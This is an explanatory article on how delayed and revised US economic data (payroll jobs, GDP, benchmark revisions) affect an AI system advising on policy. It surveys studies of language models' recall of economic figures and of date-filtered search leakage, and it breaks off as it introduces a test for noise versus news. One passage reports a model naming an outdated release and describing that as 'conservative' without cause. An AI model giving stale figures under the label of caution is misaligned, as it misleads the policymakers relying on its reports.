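# Acting on late and revised economic data when an AI system advises on policy

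## Why economic figures arrive late and then change

Central banks and finance ministries use official statistics on jobs, output and prices to help set interest rates, taxes and spending. Statistical agencies need time to collect these figures, so each one describes a month or quarter that has already ended, and the agencies revise many of them as more information comes in. These delays and revisions also affect AI advisers, which are AI systems, usually built on language models, that give analysis or recommendations to economic policymakers.

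Gross domestic product (GDP) is the total value of the goods and services an economy produces. On October 29, 2026, the Bureau of Economic Analysis estimated in *GDP Price Index* (2026) that US GDP had grown at an annual rate of 3.4 percent from July to September. On November 25, it raised the figure to 4.3 percent in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). July to September is the reference period, the time the figure describes. The 29 days between the end of September and the first release are the publication lag. The 3.4 percent figure is the first print, and the later change of 0.9 percentage points is a revision. A vintage is a data series as it stood on a given date. The November 24 vintage of US GDP growth ends in 3.4 percent, and the November 26 vintage ends in 4.3 percent.

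In October the agency's staff correctly published what the available reports supported, and a month later they had more reports. Some well-known figures are hardly ever revised. Thomas Lubik, an economist interviewed in the Richmond Fed's *Understanding the Economy as Data Revisions Happen* (2026), gives the unemployment rate and the consumer price index as examples. The unemployment rate comes from asking people whether they worked or looked for work, and there is little point in asking them again months later.

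### How the United States counts its jobs

Payroll employment, the number of jobs on employers' books, goes through more stages than most figures. Each month the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) surveys about 119,000 businesses and government agencies, which together run some 622,000 worksites and employ about a quarter of nonfarm payroll workers, according to its *CES Net Birth-Death Model*. BLS asks each one how many people were on its payroll in the pay period that includes the 12th of the month. The Congressional Research Service's *Current Employment Survey Monthly Revisions* (2025) reports that BLS then has only 10 to 16 days to collect answers, because it usually publishes on the first Friday of the next month.

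Many employers miss that deadline. In 2024 an average of 60.4 percent answered in time for the first estimate, 89 percent in time for the second and 90.9 percent in time for the third. These rates count only employers that have agreed to take part and have answered at some point in the previous six months. Among all the employers BLS selected, the response rate was 43 percent in 2024, down from about 58 percent before 2020.

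BLS estimates national employment from growth rates rather than by adding up employers' answers. Within each narrow industry, it takes the employers that answered in both the current and previous months, calculates the growth rate of their combined workforce, and applies it to the industry's previous total. For example, an invented industry has 1,000,000 jobs in September. If the employers that answered in both months had 200,000 workers in September and 200,400 in October, their workforce grew by 0.2 percent, and the industry's total rises to 1,002,000. If an employer reports late that it cut staff in October, the growth rate and October's total both fall. Because each month's total builds on the last, an error in one month carries into every later month's total.

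The monthly revisions come mainly from late answers and corrections, and partly from seasonal adjustment. Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) researchers have found no consistent pattern as to which private employers answer late, but government employers often do, and they accounted for nearly half of the unusually large revisions to May and June 2025. Seasonal adjustment removes the usual pattern of the year so that, for instance, the loss of jobs each January does not look like a slump. BLS re-estimates its seasonal factors every month, so a new month of data can alter the adjusted figures for earlier months even if no employer changes its answer. In one example from BLS slides, revisions raised job growth over two months by a combined 56,000, and half of that came from the seasonal factors. The same slides give the standard error of the monthly job change, a measure of the error that comes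 from surveying a sample, as about 82,000 for the first estimate and 73,000 for the second, so most of the sampling error remains after late answers are added.

New and closed firms are harder to count. A firm cannot enter the sample until at least a year after it hires its first worker (Decker 2026, *Measuring Payroll Employment*), and a firm that has shut down looks the same as one that has not replied. BLS first leaves out employers that did not reply, which amounts to assuming that their employment grew at the same rate as at employers that did. Jobs lost in closures therefore stay in the total, where they make up for uncounted jobs at new firms. In most years new firms create somewhat more jobs than this covers, so BLS then adds a forecast of the remainder from a statistical model. The model is fitted to about five years of records that end roughly nine months to a year before the month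 being estimated.

The forecast supplied 412,000 of the 1,023,000 jobs that BLS first reported for October 2026, before seasonal adjustment. Only the unadjusted total allows this comparison, because BLS adds the forecast before it adjusts for the season. Decker, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, calculates that the forecast supplied more than 70 percent of the private job growth published for the year to March 2025. A model fitted to past years tends to miss sudden changes in how many firms open and close, which is when policymakers most want a good figure. Since the estimates for January 2026, BLS has factored the current month's survey growth into the forecast. Decker expects this to reduce later corrections but warns that it may also exaggerate the noise in the monthly survey.

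Once a year the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) checks its survey's job estimates against a near-complete count. Almost all employers must report their workforce to state unemployment insurance offices every quarter, and these records cover about 97 percent of the jobs the survey is meant to measure, according to *BLS Establishment Survey National Estimates Revised to Incorporate March 2024 Benchmarks* (2025). In the benchmark revision, BLS replaces the survey's March level with the level from the records. To join the new March level to the previous year's, BLS assumes that the error built up at a steady rate and spreads the correction evenly over the twelve months. For the nine months after March, it applies the survey's growth rates to the new level, with updated forecasts for new and closed firms. It also recalculates five years of seasonal factors. In February 2025 these changes together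 cut the reported job growth for January 2024 from 256,000 to 119,000. The following year's correction lowered the March 2025 level by 862,000 jobs, according to the BLS *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026).

For jobs in March 2026 the calendar looks like this, with the average collection rates of 2024 standing in for that month's own:

| Release | Date | What BLS has in hand |
|---|---|---|
| First estimate | April 2026 | Answers from about 60 percent of active participants, plus the forecast for new and closed firms |
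| Second estimate | May 2026 | Answers from about 89 percent |
| Third estimate | June 2026 | Answers from about 91 percent |
| Preliminary benchmark | August 28, 2026 | Insurance records for January to March; the published series stays as it is |
| Benchmark revision | February 2027 | Insurance records for about 97 percent of jobs, and other sources for the rest |

Sheehan (2026) reports in *March 2026 preliminary benchmark revision for US payrolls -79,000* that the preliminary benchmark revision for March 2026 was minus 79,000 jobs. Job growth just one month later, in April 2026, falls into the next benchmark year, so it will not be corrected against the insurance records until February 2028.

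Because BLS spreads the correction evenly, the benchmark shows almost nothing new about which month was weak, as Decker stresses. The insurance records may also be wrong. Berger (2026), in *The Preliminary Benchmark Revision Estimate*, argues that last year's large correction arose mainly because the same firms gave different headcounts to the survey and to the insurance offices, and that nobody can be sure which count was right. BLS describes the benchmark revision as the difference between two independent counts, each with its own errors.

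### How GDP takes shape

GDP goes through a similar process with many more inputs. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes an advance estimate about a month after the quarter ends, a second estimate a month later and a third a month after that. An annual update every September revises several years of figures, and a comprehensive update about every five years may also change definitions. Lubik gives the example of such a change nearly two decades ago, when intellectual property began to be counted as investment.

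Early estimates can be revised in either direction. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) first estimated GDP growth for January to March 2026 at 2.0 percent. In May, *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 1st Quarter 2026* (2026) lowered the figure to 1.6 percent, mostly because investment and consumer spending had been weaker than first estimated. In June, BEA (2026) raised it to 2.1 percent, which would have contradicted an adviser that took the May revision as the start of a downward trend.

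The annual update brings in sources that do not exist earlier. For the update of September 30, 2026, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (2026) listed tax statistics from the Internal Revenue Service, a large yearly business survey from the Census Bureau, and accounts of state and local government finances, among others. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026) gave the period open to revision as the first quarter of 2021 through the first quarter of 2026, so a figure for early 2021 could still change more than five years later.

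GDP estimates also share the weaknesses of the statistics used to produce them. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) uses the payroll survey and monthly and quarterly Census surveys of retailers, service firms and manufacturers, and Decker notes that none of these surveys can measure business openings and closings as they happen. When the US government shutdown of October and November 2025 delayed many of the source data, BEA merged the advance and second estimates for July to September 2025 into one later release.

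Faster figures are usually less complete because employers, tax offices and local governments finish their books at different speeds. An agency that publishes early has to fill the gaps with assumptions, mostly drawn from past patterns. Lubik points out that if BEA published GDP only once a year, it would have the whole year to get the data right. But policymakers want a number every quarter, so BEA publishes early estimates and revises them later.

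### What AI does in economic policy today

AI advice can take the form of analysis, forecasting or recommendation. Analysis organises existing evidence, such as by summarising a hundred interviews. Forecasting estimates a value that nobody has yet observed, and includes nowcasts, which are statistical estimates of the present or the very recent past. A recommendation proposes a decision, such as holding or cutting interest rates.

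The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has publicly described using AI mostly for analysis. The fullest account is *Operationalizing AI at the Federal Reserve* (Waller, 2026), by Christopher Waller, a member of the Fed's Board of Governors. He says that every employee of the twelve regional Reserve Banks can use a common internal AI platform to draft, summarise and analyse. Staff use it to pull the main themes out of background papers for meetings, though Waller specifies papers unrelated to the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets interest rates. Programmers use coding assistants. In the use closest to economic advice, analysts use AI to find themes in large volumes of notes from the Reserve Banks' interviews with businesses and community leaders, and to compare them across economic cycles. In Waller's examples, AI makes the first pass and people make the decisions.

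None of these uses is a forecast of the economy or a recommendation on rates. This is only weak evidence that the Fed doesn't use AI for those purposes, because the speech is about adopting AI in everyday operations and covers the Reserve Banks, not the Board's own staff in Washington. Waller has also said that research use comes with guardrails, and that the Fed would probably not let staff run sensitive policy information through AI on a laptop during a flight, American Banker reports in *Fed's Waller says AI at central bank has strict guardrails*. The Fed's chairman, Kevin Warsh, wants to go somewhat further, from analysis towards nowcasting. The Miami Herald reports that he hopes AI-enabled tools, together with government statistics and private-sector practice, will give policymakers better real-time information. Using AI to recommend policy is still mostly confined to research, including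 simulations in which language models play the members of a rate-setting committee.

### The Federal Reserve's task force on data sources

Federal Reserve Chairman Warsh announced five task forces at a press conference on June 17, 2026, including one on the Fed's use of existing data sources. In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference* (2026), Warsh complains of old-fashioned surveys with poor response rates and calls some of what the Fed receives "echoes of history". Warsh says that company chief executives, by contrast, run their businesses on real-time information that hardly changes afterwards.

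The group's charge, according to the Federal Reserve's *Data Sources* (2026) page, is to evaluate new sources of information and consider changes in method so that policymakers get more accurate, timely and usable information about the economy. On July 9 the Federal Reserve (2026) named three outside leaders: the economists Raj Chetty of Harvard and Kevin Murphy of Chicago, and Doug McMillon, a former chief executive of Walmart. The group works independently with support from Fed staff and reports its findings to the FOMC. Warsh expected a first framing of the issues in the fall of 2026 and hoped that most or all of the task forces would finish by the end of the year. In August, in *In Our Time* (2026), he warned against basing policy on stale or inaccurate data but said the task forces' recommendations would not affect current decisions.

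The comparison with chief executives is only partly right, because a retailer can count its own sales tonight, while a national figure has to include firms that have not yet reported and some that opened last week. Brookings, a Washington research institute, has advised the task forces that the FOMC already uses real-time private data alongside the official statistics. At the San Francisco Fed's *Panel Discussion on the Value of Private-Sector Data* (2026), the bank's president, Mary Daly, called official statistics a gold standard and said the difficulty is knowing when a private signal is important enough to act on.

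An AI adviser consulted in early December 2026 would face that difficulty. It would have a GDP figure of 4.3 percent, a new estimate due on December 23, and annual updates that will reopen the quarter for years. How should it represent uncertainty about the measurement of the past, as distinct from uncertainty about the future? Meanwhile, businesses, households and local officials can see conditions around them before any agency has counted them. Suppose their accounts, or ground-level reports, describe layoffs while the first GDP estimate shows growth. The adviser could treat the reports as evidence and adjust its estimate, or it could practise deference, which means replacing its own judgment with that of the people on the ground. When, if ever, should it defer?

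## Establishing which figures were known on the day

The GDP figure that an adviser should use changed on November 25, 2026, when the second estimate replaced the first. The adviser's first task is therefore to establish which relevant figures agencies had published by the decision date, in that day's vintage. A human economist would look these up, but a language model can also produce a plausible figure for almost any quarter from memory, and its vintage can't be determined from the number alone.

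### What a language model remembers

Language models learn from text in which the same quarter's GDP growth appears in several versions. A news story gives the first estimate, a textbook written years later gives a revised figure, and a blog post may quote either one without a date. The training text also ends at the model's knowledge cutoff, so it includes no figures published later.

Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), in *Total Recall?*, tested how well Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model Anthropic released in 2024, remembers US economic data without web search or other tools. They asked it for quarterly values of real GDP growth, consumer price inflation, industrial production growth and the unemployment rate. Because a model's answers vary from run to run, they asked each question ten times and averaged the results. The ten answers for GDP growth in a single quarter had a standard deviation of nearly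 0.8 percentage points, so an adviser that relied on one answer could easily get a different number the next time.

The table shows the typical error in each decade, in percentage points, measured against fully revised figures. It uses root mean squared error, which gives extra weight to large misses.

| Decade | GDP growth | Inflation | Unemployment rate | Industrial production growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
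| 1940s | 4.37 | 1.41 | 0.67 | 14.66 |
| 1950s | 3.68 | 1.46 | 0.36 | 13.45 |
| 1960s | 3.12 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 7.41 |
| 1970s | 3.54 | 1.19 | 0.27 | 7.59 |
| 1980s | 2.36 | 0.91 | 0.12 | 5.25 |
| 1990s | 1.12 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 3.74 |
| 2000s | 1.28 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 2.77 |
| 2010s | 1.07 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 2.60 |

The model recalls unemployment figures from recent decades well enough for most purposes, but its recall of GDP is much worse. An error of one percentage point is larger than the 0.9 points by which the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) raised its estimate for the summer of 2026. The model tracked booms and recessions but missed many quarter-to-quarter swings. Its recall is better for more recent periods, which may be partly because the economy was calmer and volatile figures are harder to recall. Crane and colleagues caution against attributing all of the improvement to richer training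 text.

They also asked separately for revised GDP growth and the first print, and compared the answers with the figures BEA had published for 1980 to 2019. When they asked for the revised figure, the weighted average that best matched the answers put 0.59 on the revised figure and 0.41 on the first print. When they asked for the first print, the weights were 0.66 on the first print and 0.34 on the revised figure. Suppose GDP growth for the summer of 2026 was first printed at 3.4 percent and finally revised to 4.3 percent. A model that blended vintages in these proportions would give about 3.9 percent for the revised figure and about 3.7 percent for the first print, neither of which BEA published. The weights are averages over many quarters, so the blend in any one quarter could be quite different.

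Later quarters may also affect the model's memory of earlier ones. Crane and colleagues told the model to ignore everything after the quarter in question, then checked whether its errors were related to the next quarter's surprise, the gap between actual growth and what professional forecasters had expected. A simple comparison showed no relation, but they found one in two separate periods after controlling for current growth, past growth and the forecast itself. When the next quarter's growth beat the forecast by one point, the model's figure for the current quarter was about 0.27 points higher in 1960 to 1989 and about 0.16 points higher from 1990 on, excluding 2020. They found no relation when they pooled all the years, including the pandemic, and they call the evidence preliminary.

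### Which releases were already out

An adviser also has to know which figures existed on a given day. For each day in the 60 weeks from January 1, 2014, Crane and colleagues told the model to assume it was 5 p.m. and asked for the latest month covered by each of 13 monthly indicators, again ten times per question. They marked a day as bad for an indicator if more than half the answers named a month for which the agency had not yet published a figure.

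The model did fairly well on each indicator. It was wrong most often about consumer prices, on just under 7 percent of days. But the errors fell on different days for different indicators, so on 20.2 percent of days the model was wrong about at least one of the 13. An adviser that draws on many series would therefore often include a figure that nobody had yet seen.

Most of the wrong answers were only slightly off. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) published the December 2014 jobs report unusually late, on January 9, 2015. The model's answers treated it as available from about January 2, closer to the usual schedule. The model made the opposite error even more often, naming an old release when a newer one was out. Its written reasoning sometimes described an answer as conservative, although the question did not require caution.

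Crane and colleagues tried to correct this with a new prompt telling the model to name the newer release if it was 51 percent sure the release was out. Accuracy improved for construction spending but got worse for consumer prices, because the model named unpublished figures more often. They found no prompt that reliably reduced both errors at once.

The model's memory is also weaker for the recent past, which matters most for a decision today. Errors roughly doubled for most of the four series as the quarters approached the model's cutoff of April 2024, though this rests on only a few quarters. Crane and colleagues suggest that the training data has less text about those quarters because people had not yet finished writing about 2023. The model also gave numbers for quarters after the cutoff, up to 2027. These were forecasts, and an adviser that kept only the number could mistake one for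 a published figure.

### What newer models do

Newer models recall more, but their reports of what they can recall are unreliable. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, built a multiple-choice test from 2,226 dated US facts, including inflation, unemployment, share prices and interest rate decisions. For the economic series, the correct answer was the first published figure. To measure knowledge, they excluded number questions that a model could answer by repeating the previous month's value. With those questions removed, guessing would score about 27 percent.

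GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, chose the right value 76 percent of the time. When asked separately whether it knew each answer or was guessing, it chose "I know this value" for only 38 percent of the facts. It was still right on 61 percent of the facts it labelled as guesses. Its overall score is impressive for memory, but an adviser that used it as a data source would get about one in four of these questions wrong.

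A model's stated cutoff is not much better as a guide. Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B has a stated cutoff of December 2023, but its accuracy fell to the level of guessing after mid-2021, though it kept labelling answers as known until early 2023. Telling a model to answer as of a past date doesn't remove its memory of later events either. With that instruction, GPT-5 labelled 1 percent of outcomes as already known, down from 39 percent, but its accuracy hardly changed. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) had already found that such instructions fail to prevent accurate recall. This recall causes look-ahead bias when researchers test an AI adviser on past decisions.

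Other work suggests that models' memory of past data is often broad rather than exact. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, gave open models only a date and asked whether first-print GDP growth in that quarter was above 2 percent. Six of seven beat a model whose training ended before each year tested, so they had some memory of which years were strong. The test had too few quarters to show whether they remembered individual quarters within a year. In *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (2026), a GPT-6 model estimated the Michigan index of consumer sentiment to within 2.2 points on average, from inputs without dates. But its forecasts of the index showed no sign of the errors in its memory, so a model can remember a figure without using it in a forecast.

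For a decision made today, the danger is that the AI system uses an old figure. Look-ahead bias is mostly not a danger, because no later figures exist for the system to remember. Web search helps the system find the latest figure. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models with web search estimate US indicators every hour before each official release. When the models continued for five days after the release, their estimates moved to the published figure.

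### Building a dated record

An adviser should retrieve a figure whenever it can, rather than take it from memory. Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund found in *StatGPT* (2026) that chatbots frequently give figures that look reasonable but are wrong. Conversable Economist's *StatGPT the dangers of asking AI about statistics* (2026) describes one test in which the team entered the same request for growth rates in seven large economies ten times in one conversation. The team's remedy is to have the language model write a query to an official database, which then supplies the number.

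An ordinary database holds only the latest version of each series, so the adviser needs a vintage database. Croushore and Stark (2001), in *A real-time data set for macroeconomists*, describe the one they built at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. It holds snapshots of major US series as they stood in the middle of each quarter, starting in November 1965. The snapshot for August 1968, for example, gives quarterly output from the start of 1947 to the second quarter of 1968, as a reader would have found it in print then. They spent eight years collecting the data. Old publications often reported a revision without its release date, so Croushore and Stark had to work out what a reader could have known in, say, the second week of February.

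The Philadelphia Fed's *Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists* offers every vintage of each series for download, and for some series the first, second and third releases separately. The bank updates it at the end of each month, so a figure published last week may be missing. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis runs a larger archive called ALFRED, which began in 2006. ALFRED's *Releases* page lists 396 statistical releases with the first and last dates on which each appeared.

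ALFRED shares its web service with FRED, the bank's ordinary database, so an automated adviser can easily retrieve revised figures by mistake. According to the St. Louis Fed's *FRED® versus ALFRED®*, a query returns the data as they stand today unless the user sets two options, realtime_start and realtime_end. A query for job growth in September 2017 that omits them returns the current estimate, including all later revisions, without an error message.

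A query for observations up to September 2017 can still return today's revised figure for September. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) notes this problem in its own forecasting tools, which enforce a limit on observation dates but cannot guarantee the right vintage for sources that revise past values. The adviser has to specify both the period a figure describes and the date on which that version of the figure was current.

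The adviser should record every number with its reference period, release date, source and time of retrieval. If the reference period or release date is missing, the adviser should not use the number until it finds it. The decision date may also need a time of day, because a figure published in the morning is available to a meeting that afternoon but not to one that ended before the release. Arunkumar and colleagues follow a simple form of this procedure. They use exactly one vintage for each estimate and date the estimate to the last day of the vintage's month, when every release in the vintage is public.

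A record for December 1, 2026 could begin like this. The last row is for a case where the adviser found the October job figure on an undated web page.

| Figure | Reference period | Value | Released | What the adviser does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, annual rate | July to September 2026 | 4.3% | November 25, 2026 | Use it as the current figure; BEA's next estimate is due on December 23 |
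| GDP growth, annual rate | July to September 2026 | 3.4% | October 29, 2026 | Keep it as the first print |
| GDP growth, annual rate | January to March 2026 | 2.1% | June 2026 | Retrieve it again, because the annual update of September 30 covered this quarter |
| Preliminary benchmark revision to jobs | March 2026 | −79,000 | August 28, 2026 | Note it separately; BLS has not yet changed the monthly series |
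| Job growth | November 2026 | None | Not yet out | Leave it blank; the first Friday of the month is December 4 |
| Job growth | October 2026 | 1,023,000 | Unknown | Refuse it until the release date is found |

The blank row matters as much as the filled ones because, without it, a model might supply its own November figure and a reader might not notice that it was a guess. The 1,023,000 in the last row is the figure before seasonal adjustment, and an adviser that missed this could mistake the usual seasonal pattern for a boom. The record should therefore also include the units and any adjustment.

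The adviser then saves the whole record and does not change it, even to fix errors. The FRED Blog's *What can ALFRED do for you?* describes an index of economic policy uncertainty that showed a mistaken spike of 300 percent on January 6, 2021, which the publishers corrected the next day. Anyone who later wanted to understand advice given on January 6 would need to see the spike. If the adviser learns of a correction, it should add a new entry with its own date.

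Croushore and Stark's own forecasting test suggests that data vintages may not matter much on average. They used a simple model that predicts output growth from its four previous values, and compared forecasts made with the data available at the time with forecasts made with the data of August 1999. The typical errors were almost the same, at 2.38 and 2.40 percentage points. But the two sets of forecasts differed considerably in particular periods, such as 1976, and they suspected that other kinds of models would be more sensitive. A policymaker acts on one date at a time, and a small average difference over three decades does not rule out a large one on that date. Even where the vintage has little effect on accuracy, nobody can check whether advice was reasonable when it was given without a record of the data available then.

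### When a web search returns a later figure

Suppose that in January 2027 somebody asks the adviser to explain its December 1 recommendation. If it searches the web again, it may find the December 23 GDP estimate and base its explanation on a number that did not exist when it gave the advice. The explanation could describe the economy correctly, but it would misstate the reasons for the recommendation.

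Search engines' date filters do not reliably exclude later information. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) took about 390 forecasting questions with known answers and searched only for pages from before each question opened. At least one page contained important later information for 71 percent of the questions on Google and 81 percent on DuckDuckGo. At least one page gave away the answer for 41 percent on Google and 55 percent on DuckDuckGo. A language model did the scoring. It agreed exactly with human reviewers on 76 percent of a sample, and most disagreements were between neighbouring scores.

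The most obvious reason a date-limited search returns later information is that publishers update pages and leave the original date in place. One database of missile launches, first published in 2017, came up in a search limited to 2021 and listed launches up to 2023. In other cases an old article had a sidebar with new headlines, or a page displayed the wrong date. Sometimes an omission gave a clue to later events, as when a timeline running to 2025 mentioned no war. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) adds that the search engine's ranking of results may itself reflect later events. The problem is worse for older dates because pages have had longer to change. About 46 percent of the pages that El Lahib and colleagues retrieved for questions from 2021 contained later information, compared with 27 percent for questions from 2025.

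The questions came from a forecasting website and were mostly about events, so the rates may differ for economic statistics. They could well be worse, since an agency's web page for a series often shows only the latest release.

A second language model can filter out many of these pages, but not all. *OracleProto* (2026) checked 10,000 search results that had passed such a filter and found that 1.37 percent still contained later facts. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, a similar check flagged 1.5 percent of the results that remained after four layers of protection. An adviser reads many results for each question, so a low rate per result can still affect a larger share of questions. At least one flagged result reached the forecaster in 14 of the 76 questions that used web search. El Lahib and colleagues recommend searching a copy of the web saved at the time instead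 of filtering the live one.

Mixing vintages can do more damage than using the wrong one throughout. When BLS cut the March 2025 job level by 862,000 in its benchmark revision, it lowered the levels for the following months too. If an adviser subtracts the March level on an old web page from the April level in the revised series, April's job growth will look worse by roughly 862,000, and the adviser might report a collapse in employment that never happened. To calculate any change, it should take both levels from the same vintage.

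The September 2017 US jobs figures show how much a revision can change the way a past decision looks. Two hurricanes hit the United States around that time, and the disaster areas held 7.7 percent of the country's jobs. The first release, on October 6, showed a loss of 33,000 jobs. The next two releases showed gains of up to 38,000, according to The FRED Blog. An adviser that recommended caution on October 10 would have relied on the reported loss, but a reviewer who looked up the figure today would see a gain and might wonder why the adviser recommended caution.

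The vintage databases cover official statistics and a few private series, but not most of the other material an adviser might use, such as a company's announcement of layoffs or a local official's account of a plant closing. The adviser has to save a dated copy of such material on first reading, because the page may change later.

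## Estimating how far a first figure will be revised

With a dated record, the adviser knows which figures existed on the decision date, but it still has to judge how far they will be revised. US job growth for June 2025 was revised more than most months' figures. BLS's table of successive estimates lists 147,000 for the first estimate, 14,000 for the second and −13,000 for the third. BLS's *The Employment Situation* (2026) reports that the benchmark revision of February 2026 then lowered the figure to −20,000. A recommendation based on the first estimate in July 2025 therefore used a figure 167,000 higher than the one published in February 2026.

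### The cut of August 2025 and the dismissal that followed

On August 1, 2025, BLS cut its estimate of June's job gain to 14,000 and its estimate of May's from 144,000 to 19,000, removing 258,000 jobs in total. BLS described the revisions as "larger than normal", as quoted in Calculated Risk's *July Employment Report* (2025). The Journalist's Resource calculates that May's gain shrank by 86 percent between the first and final monthly estimates. No gain had shrunk by more than half since September 2007's.

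Hours later President Trump fired the head of the agency, Erika McEntarfer, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Fires Labor Statistics Head, Prompting Concerns About Data* (2025). The administration said she had produced the revisions to embarrass him. The charge matters to an adviser because a revision is better information than the first figure only if it is honest. The evidence strongly suggests that these revisions were.

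The revisions have ordinary causes. The FRED Blog's *Revisions to BLS employment data* (2025) compares the figures before and after seasonal adjustment, and attributes 182,000 of the combined 258,000 cut to May and June to late survey answers and 76,000 to recalculated seasonal factors. The same comparison for each month shows that the main cause differed. New seasonal factors account for about 97,000 of May's cut of 125,000. Late answers lowered June's figure by 154,000, while new seasonal factors raised it by 21,000.

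The commissioner also had no chance to shape the estimates. According to the American Statistical Association's *Statements Supporting Objective Official Statistics* (2025), the commissioner plays no part in producing them and sees them only shortly before release.

Later figures provide a further check. BLS lowered June again in September 2025, after McEntarfer had left. In August 2026 it compared the survey with unemployment insurance records for the year to March 2026, which includes May and June 2025. If BLS had wrongly removed 258,000 jobs from those two months, the records should have shown more jobs than the survey. They showed 79,000 fewer than the survey, according to BLS's *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026). The check is imperfect because errors in other months could have hidden a false cut, and because BLS compiles the records, although state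 offices collect them from employers.

Over the long run, revisions have not leaned in either direction. Since 2003, the third estimate has averaged 8,000 jobs more than the first. Economist Writing Every Day's *BLS Has Been Getting Better at Estimating Jobs* (2025) compares presidential terms and finds no bias towards Democrats. It also finds that total revisions under Trump and Biden were about a fifth of their size in the mid-1970s, when the labor force was half as large.

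The dismissal gives an adviser a reason to keep checking, since a future commissioner might feel pressure to avoid bad news. The adviser can see whether late answers and seasonal factors account for a revision, and whether the insurance records later agree. The same checks would help detect a figure that somebody had pushed up. In September 2025 the Labor Department's inspector general opened a review that covers how BLS revises its monthly job data, according to Bloomberg Government's *Labor Inspector General Initiates Review of BLS ‘Challenges’* (2025).

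### How large revisions usually are

The table shows how much US job growth was revised between the first and third estimates, in thousands of jobs a month. The last column ignores the direction of the revisions, so upward and downward ones do not cancel out.

| Year | Average revision | Average size of revision |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | −3 | 19 |
| 2017 | −5 | 31 |
| 2018 | +12 | 34 |
| 2019 | +8 | 34 |
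| 2020 | −60 | 130 |
| 2021 | +159 | 181 |
| 2022 | −6 | 28 |
| 2023 | −30 | 51 |
| 2024 | −20 | 48 |
| 2025 (ten months) | −57 | 57 |

The 2025 row leaves out October, which has no first estimate because of the government shutdown, and December, whose third estimate came later. The other ten months were all revised down. In 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic, eleven of the twelve months were revised up. The average size of a revision since 2003 has been 51,000, but few years have been close to it. An adviser that took its error margin from 2016 would have been far too confident in 2021.

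Falling response rates have not clearly made revisions larger. In March 2025, the San Francisco Fed's *Do Low Survey Response Rates Threaten Data Dependence?* found that recent revisions to jobs and consumer prices were in line with their pre-pandemic averages. After the August cut, the San Francisco Fed's *Update on Payroll Employment Gains Data Revisions* called the new revisions large but similar to other large ones over the past 60 years. Even so, according to Legis1's summary of a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, people the office interviewed said the jobs report generally meets users' needs but that occasional large revisions make it less useful for timely decisions.

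Benchmark revisions come on top of the monthly ones. All the numbers below are before seasonal adjustment.

| Benchmark month | Preliminary revision | Final revision |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | −306,000 | −187,000 |
| March 2024 | −818,000 | −598,000 |
| March 2025 | −911,000 | −862,000 |
| March 2026 | −79,000 | Due February 2027 |

Other accounts give the seasonally adjusted figure for March 2025, −898,000. Neis (2026), in *National Employment Benchmark*, also compares the preliminary numbers with seasonally adjusted final ones, −266,000 for 2023 and −589,000 for 2024. An adviser that mixes adjusted and unadjusted figures will misjudge how much the preliminary figure usually changes.

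Over the ten years before the latest announcement, the benchmark revision averaged 0.2 percent of all jobs, ignoring direction. That is a little over 300,000 jobs, or about 26,000 for each month of the year it covers. The 2025 revision was 0.5 percent. The Cleveland Fed's *BLS Benchmark Revisions* (2026) tested whether the large recent revisions mark a lasting change in the series and found no sign that they do, even with data back to 1965.

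Some of the largest benchmark revisions have come at economic turning points. *Jobs Revisions Show Small Loss, Manufacturing Among Big Losers* (Baker, 2026) lists an upward revision of 752,000 jobs for 2006, at the peak of the housing boom, and a downward revision of 902,000 for 2009, after the collapse. Axios' *Trump firing of BLS head imperils trust in economic data* (2025) reports the same pattern in large monthly revisions. First figures therefore tend to be least reliable when policymakers most need to know that conditions have changed.

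GDP has had similarly important revisions. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) first estimated that US GDP fell at an annual rate of 3.8 percent in the last quarter of 2008. A month later it revised the fall to 6.2 percent, and later annual updates put it above 8 percent. Congress passed its stimulus package between the first and second estimates, when the official figure was less than half of what BEA now reports.

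Britain's revision went the other way and took longer. In September 2023 the Office for National Statistics raised its estimate of growth in 2021 from 7.6 to 8.7 percent and reduced the estimated fall in 2020 from 11.0 to 10.4 percent. These changes moved the economy's estimated size at the end of 2021 from 1.2 percent below its pre-pandemic level to 0.6 percent above it. For nearly two years, anyone advising the Treasury on how much output was left to recover had been working from figures that showed a shortfall at the end of 2021 instead of a gain.

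These are extreme cases. BEA's figure for quarterly growth typically changes by about half a percentage point between the first and second estimates, and by more than a point between the first and the latest. The November 2026 revision from 3.4 to 4.3 percent was nearly twice the usual size for a second estimate.

### Noise and news

The average size of past revisions gives an adviser an error margin, but whether to change the estimate itself depends on whether the revisions are mostly noise or mostly news.

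If a first print contains noise, it equals the true figure plus an error. A month that looks unusually strong probably is strong, but the error probably also raised the figure. Later estimates will on average be closer to normal, and an adviser can allow for that on release day. If revisions are news, the first print was already the best estimate from the available information. The revision comes from information that did not exist yet, so nothing known on release day helps to predict it.

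The economists N. Gregory Mankiw and Matthew Shapiro published a test in 1986 that separates the two. Call the first print p, the later figure f and the revision r, so that r = f − p. Then take many past months and fit a straight line:

r = a + b × p

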